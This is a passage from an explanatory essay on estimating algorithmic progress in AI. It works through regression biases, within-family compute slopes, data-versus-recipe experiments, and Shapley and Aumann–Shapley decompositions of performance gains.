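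A simple calculation with the formula gives similar results. Suppose datasets grow at 0.95 a year, so effective data grows at 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. If S is a quarter of V, the regression estimates growth in effective data of 1.40/1.25 = 1.12, which leaves 0.17 for better methods. If S is minus a quarter of V, it estimates 1.40/0.75 = 1.87, which leaves 0.92.

Whitfill's only evidence about the size of the bias in practice is the difference between the data exponents, 0.37 in experiments and 0.04 in the regression. The experiments keep the algorithms fixed, so this selection bias cannot affect them. If the true exponent is 0.37 and the time coefficient is correct, the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Data efficiency would then double about every seven years instead of every nine months. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could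 differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their sample. In the 2026 review, Ho accepted that progress might be up to nine times slower than they had estimated, and described the criticism as potentially devastating.

However, selection bias alone is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the exponents. The ninefold figure corrects β but leaves the time coefficient unchanged, but in Whitfill's own equations a bias that lowers β also raises the time coefficient. Correcting both would reduce the growth of effective data to 0.04/0.37, or 11%, of the regression's estimate. Since the regression put progress in data efficiency at 0.90 a year, the corrected rate would be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. At a growth rate of 0.95, which roughly reproduces the simulation, methods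 would have become worse over time. Scale or some other fault in the equation must therefore explain much of the difference, at least in this simplified model with one input. The ninefold figure is a reason to distrust the regression's estimate, but not a reliable correction to it.

### Remedies that firm-level studies use

Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed a way round the problem in 1996. If a firm's decisions depend on its productivity, an economist can infer its productivity from those decisions and control for it. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu used this method to study Spanish manufacturers, inferring productivity from their purchases of labour and materials. They found that technology that made labour more productive raised output by about 1.5% a year, and technology that made all inputs more productive raised it by about the same amount.

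This method needs a decision that depends on a developer's productivity and little else. The decision to do a large training run is a poor candidate, since it may reflect good algorithms, a lot of money or early access to chips. Separate coefficients for each developer, which Mertens and colleagues used, can remove lasting differences between companies but not changes within a company. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, he suggests looking for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

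### Estimating the effect of compute within model families

Developers often release a family of models of different sizes, all trained with the same methods and data. Differences within a family therefore show what compute adds when the methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues used this fact in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that the capability of model i is

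y_i = b ln C_i + q_i

where C_i is its training compute and q_i is the quality of its algorithms and data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the slope b separately in each family, and take the average.
2. Subtract b ln C_i from each model's capability to find q_i.
3. Measure how fast q rises each year among the leading models, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain as exp(yearly rise in q/b).

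The three families with enough data were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average slope was 0.168. Among models that were the most capable at release, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain was exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the slope in two other ways. They fitted a line through all the models with known compute, ignoring release dates, and they ran an ordinary least squares regression on both compute and release date.

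| How they estimated the slope | Slope b | Yearly gain, models with the highest capability | Yearly gain, models with the highest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within families | 0.168 | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Least squares with a time trend | about 0.12 | 20-fold (all models) | |

The most quoted estimate from all the models, the 3.5-fold gain, follows the models with the highest q. It should therefore be compared with the 9-fold gain within families rather than the 6-fold gain.

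The line through all the models is too steep because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The slope therefore includes some of the benefit of better methods, which makes q too small. If compute grew perfectly steadily, the slope would be b + c/g instead of b. Ho and colleagues recognise that this approach underestimates progress, but it lets them use many more models.

Least squares would instead overstate the gain if its slope is too low. Its time trend of 0.37 and its 20-fold gain imply a slope of about 0.12. With the slope from the families, the same time trend would give only about a 9-fold gain, so most of the difference between the 6-fold and 20-fold estimates comes from the slope. The bias Whitfill describes could lower the slope if developers with better methods used less compute than others at the same date. Errors in the estimates of training compute would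 also lower it, because random error in an input weakens its apparent effect. Ho and colleagues do not try to distinguish these causes. They use least squares only as a rough check because compute and algorithms improved together.

The estimate from the families deals with selection most directly, since every model in a family has the same methods. But it depends on twelve models from one company, and the families disagree:

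| Family | Slope b | Yearly gain, models with the highest capability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The slope may also be too low if a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, because all the extra compute then goes into parameters, which is usually less effective than dividing it between parameters and data. The method also assumes that better algorithms raise q without changing b, which is wrong for algorithms whose benefit depends on scale.

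### What else the time trend includes

Even with the correct slope, the remainder includes better data as well as better algorithms. If removing spam and duplicates from a dataset improves a model, the language-model regression counts the improvement as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, considers it misleading to call this remainder "algorithmic progress".

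A comparison in Epoch AI's review supports this view. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms could explain so much. Over the same period, developers replaced mostly unfiltered web pages with heavily processed and partly synthetic text, and spent billions of dollars on data. Millidge also thinks that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more than they did in 2022 to 2024, and mentions reinforcement learning and a new optimiser, Muon.

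Distillation adds another unmeasured input. It trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's own training run would see an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold.

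Yet distillation does not seem to explain most of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate and still found a 6-fold gain per year. When they included these models, which also added a fourth model family, the estimate was about 5-fold. This test is imperfect because companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation or synthetic data.

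Post-training is harder to account for. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. This has little effect on perplexity, so the older language-model regression mostly misses it. Benchmark scores capture the improvement, but few companies publish how much compute they used for post-training. If the compute figure leaves it out, the time trend includes the gains from that compute. Training compute also excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer a question. Ho's own best guess, which is meant to account for all training compute, is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

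Developers could also raise the time trend by preparing models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with those on which they had not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published results, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant.

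The most direct evidence on data quality comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations from scratch at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some at other amounts of compute up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because a model's loss depends partly on the text it learned from, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

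| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Newer data therefore saved about three times as much compute as newer recipes. Patel and Han chose the data and recipes themselves, so neither could depend on a developer's skill or budget, and Whitfill's selection problem does not arise.

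The result may not hold for the largest models, which use millions of times more compute than those in the experiment. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for the largest models, because they can learn from a lot of mediocre text without losing much. Many recipe improvements also make very large training runs stable or affordable, and a small experiment cannot detect these benefits. This may partly explain why the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below the 3-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published language models. The experiment also left out synthetic data and post-training, and a different set of benchmarks might have favoured different data.

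Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. A model that adds a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. But effects that add up on a benchmark do not necessarily multiply when converted into compute. The separate gains, 12-fold for newer data and 3.7-fold for the newer recipe, multiply to 44-fold, about three times the joint gain of 15-fold. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and data, newer data gives only about a 4-fold gain after the newer recipe, and the newer recipe gives only about a 1.25-fold gain after the newer data.

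## Shapley values for splitting a gain between inputs and algorithms

In Patel and Han's experiment, the amount of compute saved by newer data depends on whether one updates the data or the recipe first. Erdil and Besiroglu faced the same problem with their equation for image classifiers, as did Ho and colleagues with theirs for language models. Both groups used Shapley values, which average over every possible order.

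### Dividing a gain between two factors

Suppose a developer replaces an old system with one that has better algorithms and more compute, and the score rises from 40 to 90. To divide the gain, an analyst also needs the scores of two mixed systems. Suppose the new algorithms score 50 with the old compute, and the old algorithms score 60 with the new compute. Game theorists call these four scores coalition values. Each is the score the developer gets by making neither change, only one of them, or both.

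If the developer improves the algorithms first, they add 10 points, or 20% of the gain. If the developer buys the compute first, the algorithms then add 30 points, or 60%. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 20 points or 40%. Written with A for algorithms and C for compute, it is

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AC) − v(C)]

Here v(∅) is the score of the old system, v(A) and v(C) are the scores with only one change, and v(AC) is the score with both.

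The two orders give different answers because the changes interact. The interaction is the part of the joint gain that neither change produces alone:

I = v(AC) − v(A) − v(C) + v(∅)

In the example, the changes add 10 and 20 points separately but 50 together, so I is 20. The Shapley values can also be written in terms of I:

φ_A = v(A) − v(∅) + I/2

φ_C = v(C) − v(∅) + I/2

Each factor receives the gain it produces alone plus half the interaction. The interaction is negative when the changes overlap and each leaves less for the other to improve.

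Patel and Han's results have a large negative interaction. On a logarithmic scale, the formula divides their 15-fold joint saving into about 7-fold for newer data and 2.2-fold for the newer recipe.

Dividing the interaction equally is a convention, and the four scores provide no evidence for it. If a method works only on a large computer, the extra gain requires both, and no experiment could show that one caused more of it than the other.

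### The general formula and its axioms

With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The first bracket is the weight, which is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i after those factors. With three factors, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other factor comes before it, and 1/3 when it comes last.

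This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, set out for economists:

- **Exact addition:** the contributions add up to the whole gain, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry:** the order in which an analyst lists or removes the factors makes no difference.
- **No credit without effect:** a factor that never changes the outcome receives zero.
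- **Linearity:** if an analyst doubles the outcome, every contribution doubles, and if the outcome is the sum of two others, so are the contributions.

Linearity covers changes of unit, such as from fractions to percentages. It does not cover curved transformations, such as from accuracy to log-odds.

Audoly and colleagues work through an example in which the outcome equals β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃. X₃ affects the outcome only through its product with X₂, yet it receives half of the product term, β₃X₂X₃/2. X₂ receives the other half plus β₂X₂. The constant β₀ is not part of any contribution because the method divides only the change from a reference point. Audoly and colleagues also warn that contributions can be negative, so reading them as proportions is misleading.

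### One gain in three metrics

Suppose a capability index rises from −2 to 2, with better algorithms adding 1 and more compute adding 3, and no interaction between them on the index. We can convert the index into accuracy with the logistic function, and separately into an error that starts at 1 and shrinks as exp(−gain), where the gain is the rise in the index.

| | Index | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
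| Old algorithms, old compute | −2 | 11.9% | 1.000 |
| New algorithms, old compute | −1 | 26.9% | 0.368 |
| Old algorithms, new compute | 1 | 73.1% | 0.050 |
| New algorithms, new compute | 2 | 88.1% | 0.018 |
| **Algorithmic share of the gain** | **25%** | **20%** | **34%** |

For accuracy, algorithms add 15 of the 76 percentage points gained, whether they are added before or after compute. The interaction is still zero, but their share falls because compute moves accuracy through the steep middle of the logistic curve in both orders, while algorithms always act near one of its flat ends.

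For error, the order matters a great deal. Algorithms remove 0.632 of the error if they come first and only 0.032 if they come last, so their share could be anywhere from 3% to 64%. The interaction is −0.60, because whichever change comes first leaves little error for the other to remove. Each factor loses half of this, or 0.30. That loss is proportionally larger for algorithms, but they started with far more than a quarter of the credit because even a small first step removes most of the error.

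The compute-equivalent gain is the same in all three columns because two systems with the same index also have the same accuracy and the same error. If the index rises by 0.5 for each unit of ln(compute), the old algorithms need exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4 times as much compute to match the new ones, whichever metric is used.

### Published shares for image classifiers

The equation of Erdil and Besiroglu predicts accuracy for any combination of release date, compute and number of training images. They used it to divide the difference between pairs of well-known models into three parts, with the release date standing for algorithms. They did so once in accuracy and once in log-odds. Three of their eleven pairs show the range:

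| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none | 70.6% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.0% |

Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the algorithmic share as 25% to 70% and the compute share as 30% to 55%, although the compute share does not exceed 50% in any of the eleven pairs. They conclude that the two were about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

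The log-odds results are reassuring, but the choice of metric can still matter. The results are similar to those for accuracy partly because these models cover a limited range, from about 63% accuracy for AlexNet to 91% for ViT-e. If the index in the worked example were log-odds over that range, and algorithms still supplied a quarter of the rise, their share of the accuracy gain would also be 25%. The logistic curve bends fairly evenly over this range, and averaging over the orders cancels most of the effect of such a bend. The share fell to 20% in the example because accuracy rose from 12% to 88%, where the curve bends first one way and then the other.

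### Published shares for language models

Ho and colleagues divided the fall in predicted perplexity among four factors: more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters, and more efficient use of data. The first two are inputs, and the last two are algorithmic progress.

| Pair | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Algorithms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
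| 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% |

RNNs (recurrent neural networks) and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an improved kind of RNN) read text one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced them, processes many tokens in parallel. The last column adds the two efficiency columns.

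The 5–40% range for algorithms comes from tables like this one and is the spread across twelve pairs of models, not a confidence interval for a single quantity. The published shares are point estimates, so they omit the considerable uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. That uncertainty especially affects the split between the two kinds of efficiency.

The algorithmic share is smaller for the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that spending on compute accelerated. They also considered that the transformer was a pivotal advance with nothing comparable after it, or that innovation was slowing down, but their estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not fall after 2018 and, if anything, rose slightly.

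Most of these shares are well below algorithms' 42% share of the growth in effective compute. One reason is that effective compute gives equal weight to doubling parameters and doubling data, but the fitted loss equation does not. Doubling the parameters shrinks the model-size term by 4.6%, while doubling the data shrinks the data term by 2.7%. The equation attributes nearly all algorithmic progress to data efficiency, where a doubling shrinks the term by the smaller percentage.

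### Choosing the endpoints and the factors

The choice of which two models to compare can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Data gets no credit for the gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 because both were trained on the same 1.28 million images, and algorithms get 71%. For the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which used far more data and compute, algorithms get 25%.

Release dates affect the split especially directly because the fitted equations measure algorithmic progress only by date. GPT-2 came out soon after the 2018 transformer, so the estimated algorithmic progress between them is small, whatever the two developers did differently. Between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer, algorithms receive 20.8% of the gain. That figure reflects two years of average progress rather than the specific benefit of the new architecture.

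The split also depends on where the index starts. If algorithms still add 1 to the index and compute still adds 3, but the index starts at 0 instead of −2, the algorithmic share of the gain in accuracy is 27% instead of 20%.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as one factor. In the error column of the worked example, suppose the 3 units from compute consist of 1.5 from a larger model and 1.5 from a longer training run. If the analyst treats these as separate factors, the algorithmic share drops from 34% to 27%, although neither system has changed. The share drops because algorithms now come first in a third of the orders instead of half, and when returns diminish, a factor gets most of its credit from the orders in which it comes first. If the analyst instead keeps compute whole and divides the algorithms into two equal innovations, the combined share of the algorithms rises from 34%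 to 36%.

Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value reduces this problem by first dividing the gain among groups of factors, then dividing each group's share among its members. Economists use it when several variables belong together, and *Inequality decomposition values* applies it to sources of income. Further divisions within a group no longer change the group's total, but the result still depends on which groups the analyst chooses.

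Erdil and Besiroglu also divided algorithmic progress into better use of compute and better use of data, which received 36.0% and 5.6% of the gain between AlexNet and ViT-e. The two parts add up exactly to the original algorithmic share in every row of their results, which ordinary Shapley values with four separate factors would not guarantee. Ho and colleagues use four factors from the start, so their language shares differ from the vision shares in how the factors are grouped as well as in the metric.

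### Predictions for systems that nobody built

Shapley values require eight coalition values for three factors and sixteen for four. In each case, only two belong to the actual old and new models. The others describe mixtures, such as a 2012 language model with GPT-3's parameters and data, or GPT-3's methods in a model as small as those of 2012. Hardly anyone built such systems, so the fitted equation has to predict how well they would have performed.

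Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their equation may extrapolate badly to amounts of compute or data far from those in their sample. It can even predict the accuracy of a model trained on more images than its compute could process.

The sample also contains little evidence about the interaction between compute and algorithms, because researchers seldom publish results for new methods with very little compute or old methods with a great deal. The estimated interaction therefore depends largely on the form of the equation.

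*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how such a prediction can go wrong. Better algorithms multiply the benefit of compute until their quality A reaches the amount of compute T, at which point capability stalls at T². Suppose A and T both rise from 10 to 1,000, which raises capability from 100 to 1,000,000. An equation that simply multiplies A by T fits both points perfectly. It predicts that capability would have reached 10,000 with the new algorithms and the old compute, but in the example it would have stayed at 100. On a logarithmic scale, the equation gives algorithms half of the gain, while the correct coalition values give them a quarter.

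This concern has empirical support. Gundlach and colleagues found that measured algorithmic progress depends strongly on the scale of compute, and Ho and colleagues caution that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models.

A few people have built such mixtures. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by more than half by adding modern techniques, without using more data or compute. But a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network performed poorly. The value of "new algorithms, old compute" therefore depends on which new algorithms one chooses.

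### An experiment with all four combinations

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new SAT solvers with old and new computers, to see whether new solvers on an old computer could beat old solvers on a new one. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true or false values for a logical formula's variables that make the whole formula true.

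The old solvers were Grasp, zChaff and siege, from 1996 to 2003, and the new ones were Glucose, CaDiCal and MapleSat19, from 2016 to 2019. The computers were a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. On average, the solvers in each group solved this many:

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 52.7 | 93.7 |
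| 2019 computer | 80.0 | 191.0 |

Fichte and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but their four averages are enough to calculate them. New solvers add 41 solved problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one, an average of 76. New hardware adds 27.3 with the old solvers and 97.3 with the new ones, an average of 62.3. Algorithms therefore receive 55% of the total gain of 138.3 problems, and hardware receives 45%. When the gain is measured in log-odds, the algorithmic share is 53%.

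The order matters much more than the metric here. Algorithms would receive 30% of the gain if they came first and 80% if they came last. The interaction accounts for 70 problems, about half of the gain.

Fichte and colleagues compared only the two mixed combinations and found a slight advantage for new solvers on old hardware (93.7 problems against 80.0). With two factors, this comparison always favors the same factor as the Shapley values do. Each factor receives half of the same interaction, so the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between the two mixed combinations, which is 13.7 problems here.

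The same calculation for other choices of solver gives these results:

| Old and new solvers | Algorithmic share | Interaction as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two teams | 55% | 51% |
| Problems solved by any member of each team | 50% | 33% |
| siege and Glucose | 54% | 17% |
| Grasp and MapleSat19 | 50% | 94% |

The algorithmic share hardly changes, but the interaction varies widely. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Neither the newer solver nor the newer computer helped much alone, and nearly all of the improvement required both. A 50:50 Shapley split would also result if each change had independently supplied half the gain, so the shares alone don't show the interaction, which is the most important fact about this pair.

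Fichte and colleagues were not sure why MapleSat19 did poorly on the old computer, but they suspected that its data structures and strong tuning for modern hardware contributed. If so, some apparent algorithmic progress is adaptation to better hardware and would have had little value in 1999.

Even with real measurements, the result also depends on the choice of endpoints. Fichte and colleagues left out some weaker old solvers, such as SATO, which solved 15 problems on the old computer and 19 on the new one. If SATO represented the old algorithms and the average of the new solvers represented the new ones, algorithms would get 71% of the gain. They also had to choose problems that were within reach of the old machines but still challenging for the new ones, and the result might not hold for a different set. All the solvers, old and new, benefited from modern operating systems and compilers,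 which the experiment does not count as algorithmic progress.

### Dividing a gain along a path

The two-factor Shapley value averages two extreme histories. In one, algorithms improve completely before compute grows at all, and in the other, compute grows completely before algorithms improve. In reality, both change gradually. Path-based methods divide the gain into many small steps, credit each factor for its part in every step, and add up the results. With t for the release date and x for ln(compute), a small step in performance is

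dv = (∂v/∂t) dt + (∂v/∂x) dx

The contribution of algorithms is the sum of the first term along the path, and that of compute is the sum of the second.

A Divisia index uses the path that history actually took. In growth accounting, Hulten (1978) expressed productivity growth as the difference between a Divisia index of final demand and one of primary inputs. The weights change continuously with the economy, so two histories with the same beginning and end can give different answers. In the error column of the worked example, algorithms get more credit if most of their improvement came early, when there was still a lot of error to remove.

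The vision results allow a rough approximation of this approach. Comparing AlexNet directly with ViT-e attributes 42% of the gain to algorithms. Dividing the gains from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and from ResNet-50 to ViT-e separately, then weighting each share by the improvement in accuracy, attributes about 50% to algorithms. With ResNeXt-101 as the intermediate model, the share is about 56%. The weights come from differences between the later rows of Erdil and Besiroglu's table, because the error reductions it lists for the two early pairs are inconsistent with the rest.

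The Aumann–Shapley method follows a straight path, on which every factor has completed the same fraction of its change at any moment. Economists developed it to divide joint costs, such as those of a telephone network. *Cost sharing* describes its prices as a natural extension of average-cost pricing from one product to several. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) explains that the method calculates a Shapley value in which every unit of every good is a separate player. For AI, this would mean cutting compute growth and algorithmic improvement into many small pieces and averaging each piece's contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could be added.

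In the worked example, algorithms supply a quarter of every small step in the index along a straight path in release date and ln(compute). They therefore receive 25% of the gain, whether it is measured in the index, accuracy or error. Dividing compute into several factors does not change this share either. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* uses a version of this property, "No Merging or Splitting", as one of the three axioms that define the method for indivisible goods.

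The straight path also needs fewer implausible predictions, because it passes through systems with intermediate methods and amounts of compute, which resemble those that developers trained. It doesn't require predicting how a 2012 method would perform with the largest modern compute budget.

The analyst still has to decide what "straight" means. Suppose compute in the example grows by equal amounts instead of equal percentages as algorithms steadily improve. Most of compute's logarithmic growth then comes near the start, when error is falling fastest, and the algorithmic share of the fall in error drops from 25% to 7%.

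The Aumann–Shapley method also has a theoretical drawback. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin proved that it cannot guarantee demand monotonicity, the requirement that someone who demands more of a good never pays less in total. Applied to AI, the method could give compute less credit for a larger increase. Methods that average over whole orders, as the Shapley value does, can satisfy this requirement but give up average-cost pricing for interchangeable goods.

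*Applied cost allocation* reports that economists recommended Aumann–Shapley prices for decades but seldom used them, partly because calculating them requires first estimating a complete cost function. For AI, the fitted equations for vision and language already provide the equivalent function, so the calculation would be fairly easy, though its accuracy would depend on how accurate those equations are.

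Economists often have good reasons to prefer the ordinary Shapley value. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) made it a general framework for questions such as how much each source of income contributes to inequality. Audoly and colleagues recommend it for complicated economic models because removing one factor at a time gives contributions that depend on the order and may not add up to the total. The Shapley value solves both problems, and it requires only the outcome for each combination of factors, not a path between them.

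This is an advantage when a factor has no intermediate states. Compute can grow by 1%, but a language model either uses the transformer architecture or does not. An analyst who wants to credit the transformer separately has to compare models with and without it.

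## Shapley shares of the differences between models

The Shapley value can also divide the differences among hundreds of models, instead of the gain from one old system to a new one. Mertens and colleagues used it this way to calculate the variance shares for their 809 language models.

### Dividing R-squared among regressors

A regression's R-squared (R²) is the fraction of the variance in the outcome that the regression explains. It is 0 if the regression predicts no better than the average outcome, and 1 if it predicts every model's outcome exactly. To divide R² among the regressors, an analyst fits a separate regression for every combination of them and uses its R² as that combination's coalition value. A regressor's share is the average amount it adds to R² over all the orders in which the regressors could enter.

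*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces this method to a 1980 book by Lindeman and two co-authors. Statisticians rediscovered it several times before Stufken pointed out in 1992 that it was the Shapley value. R² suits the method because it starts at zero, never falls when a regressor is added, and cannot exceed one, so each share is a fraction of the total variance.

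When an analyst divides a gain between two dates, the coalition values are levels of performance, and the order matters because the changes interact. For R², the coalition values measure how well an equation fits, and correlation between the regressors makes the order matter even if their effects simply add up.

Suppose that compute alone explains 50% of the variance, and that release date has a correlation of 0.6 with compute but no effect of its own. If the date enters the regression first, it explains 0.6² × 50%, or 18%, because it partly stands in for compute. If it enters second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 9%, and compute gets the remaining 41%. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, point out that a variable can receive credit even when its coefficient is zero. They warn that the method does not identify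 causes when regressors are correlated.

### The equation and the data

Mertens and colleagues fit this equation by ordinary least squares:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ_period + ν_developer + ε

Here p is the MMLU-Pro score, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero, and C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The period effect δ represents progress that all developers shared, and takes one value for each of three release periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer effect ν, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", takes one value for each of ten major developers and for each of three groups of other developers (small, medium and large). The residual ε is what is specific to each model. The earliest period and the small developers are the baselines, so their effects are zero.

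The Shapley calculation uses Wendelspiess Chavez Juarez's *SHAPLEY2*, a program that can treat a group of variables as one factor. The three factors are compute, release period and developer.

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested models that anyone can download. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, and collected training token counts by hand. Many of the models are fine-tuned variants, meaning someone trained an existing base model a little further, and 770 leaderboard models derive from only 211 base models. Variants usually take their token count from the base model, so compute cannot explain why two variants of the same base model score differently.

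Companies rarely publish the size of their largest proprietary models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates by Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst who is not the study's co-author Neil Thompson. Thompson (2026) explains that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and perhaps as many as 4 trillion. He bases the estimates partly on benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro scores. The regression is therefore partly circular for these models, since a high score can raise the compute estimate that is then used to explain the score. Without the 16 models, compute remains the largest source of progress at the frontier.

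Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Including them left the variance shares unchanged but made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the reduction varies by benchmark. In the regression, a tenfold reduction corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds, more than the 0.69 attributed to all shared progress. The exclusion may therefore remove the largest algorithmic advance of the period.

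### The shares in four samples

Compute explains 32% of the variance among all 809 models. Release period and developer together explain 21%, and the remaining 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%, release period and developer together explain 19%, and 36% is unexplained.

Mertens and colleagues also split the major developers' models into halves by training compute. Across all four samples, release period explains 3–10% of the variance and developer explains 14–34%. The compute-equivalent gain from shared progress varies much more. Applying the study's formula, 10^(δ/β), to its coefficients for each sample gives these results:

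| Sample | Models | Unexplained variance | Gain, earliest to latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 47% | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 36% | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 32% | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 39% | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51-fold gain is so large mainly because the compute coefficient in that sample is only 0.47, compared with 1.10 for the models with less compute. With a smaller coefficient, it takes a larger increase in compute to match a given improvement in score. The overall figure of 7.5 therefore describes all the models together, most of them from smaller developers, and may not apply to any one group of them.

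The timing is also odd, because the whole 7.5-fold gain came between the earliest period and the middle one. In the full sample, the effect is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the latest, so the regression shows no shared progress between those two.

The 3–10% shares also leave out some of what better methods contributed. A technique that only one company uses counts towards the developer effect, and a technique that the company uses in only some of its models counts towards the residual. In the regression, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile from the same major developer. But the developer effect and the residual also include better data, specialised fine-tuning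 and errors in the compute estimates, so they don't isolate the contribution of algorithms either.

### Why a 7.5-fold gain explains so little

R² depends on how widely the regressors vary as well as on how strongly they affect the outcome. With a single regressor X, slope b and residual u, the formula is

R² = b² V(X) / (b² V(X) + V(u))

where V is the variance. Williams (2015), in *Computing R2/Evils of R2*, compares two populations with a residual variance of 27. In one, the slope is 3, the variance of X is 4, and R² is 57%. In the other, the slope is only 2, but the variance of X is 16, and R² is 70%. The regressor with the weaker effect explains more because it varies more. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, concludes that R² is not a measure of influence and describes only the particular sample from which it comes.

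The same formula gives a rough estimate for language models. Compute differs 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is 3.1 on a base-10 log scale. If log compute follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 0.95. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.79 gives a standard deviation of 0.75 in log-odds and a variance of 0.56.

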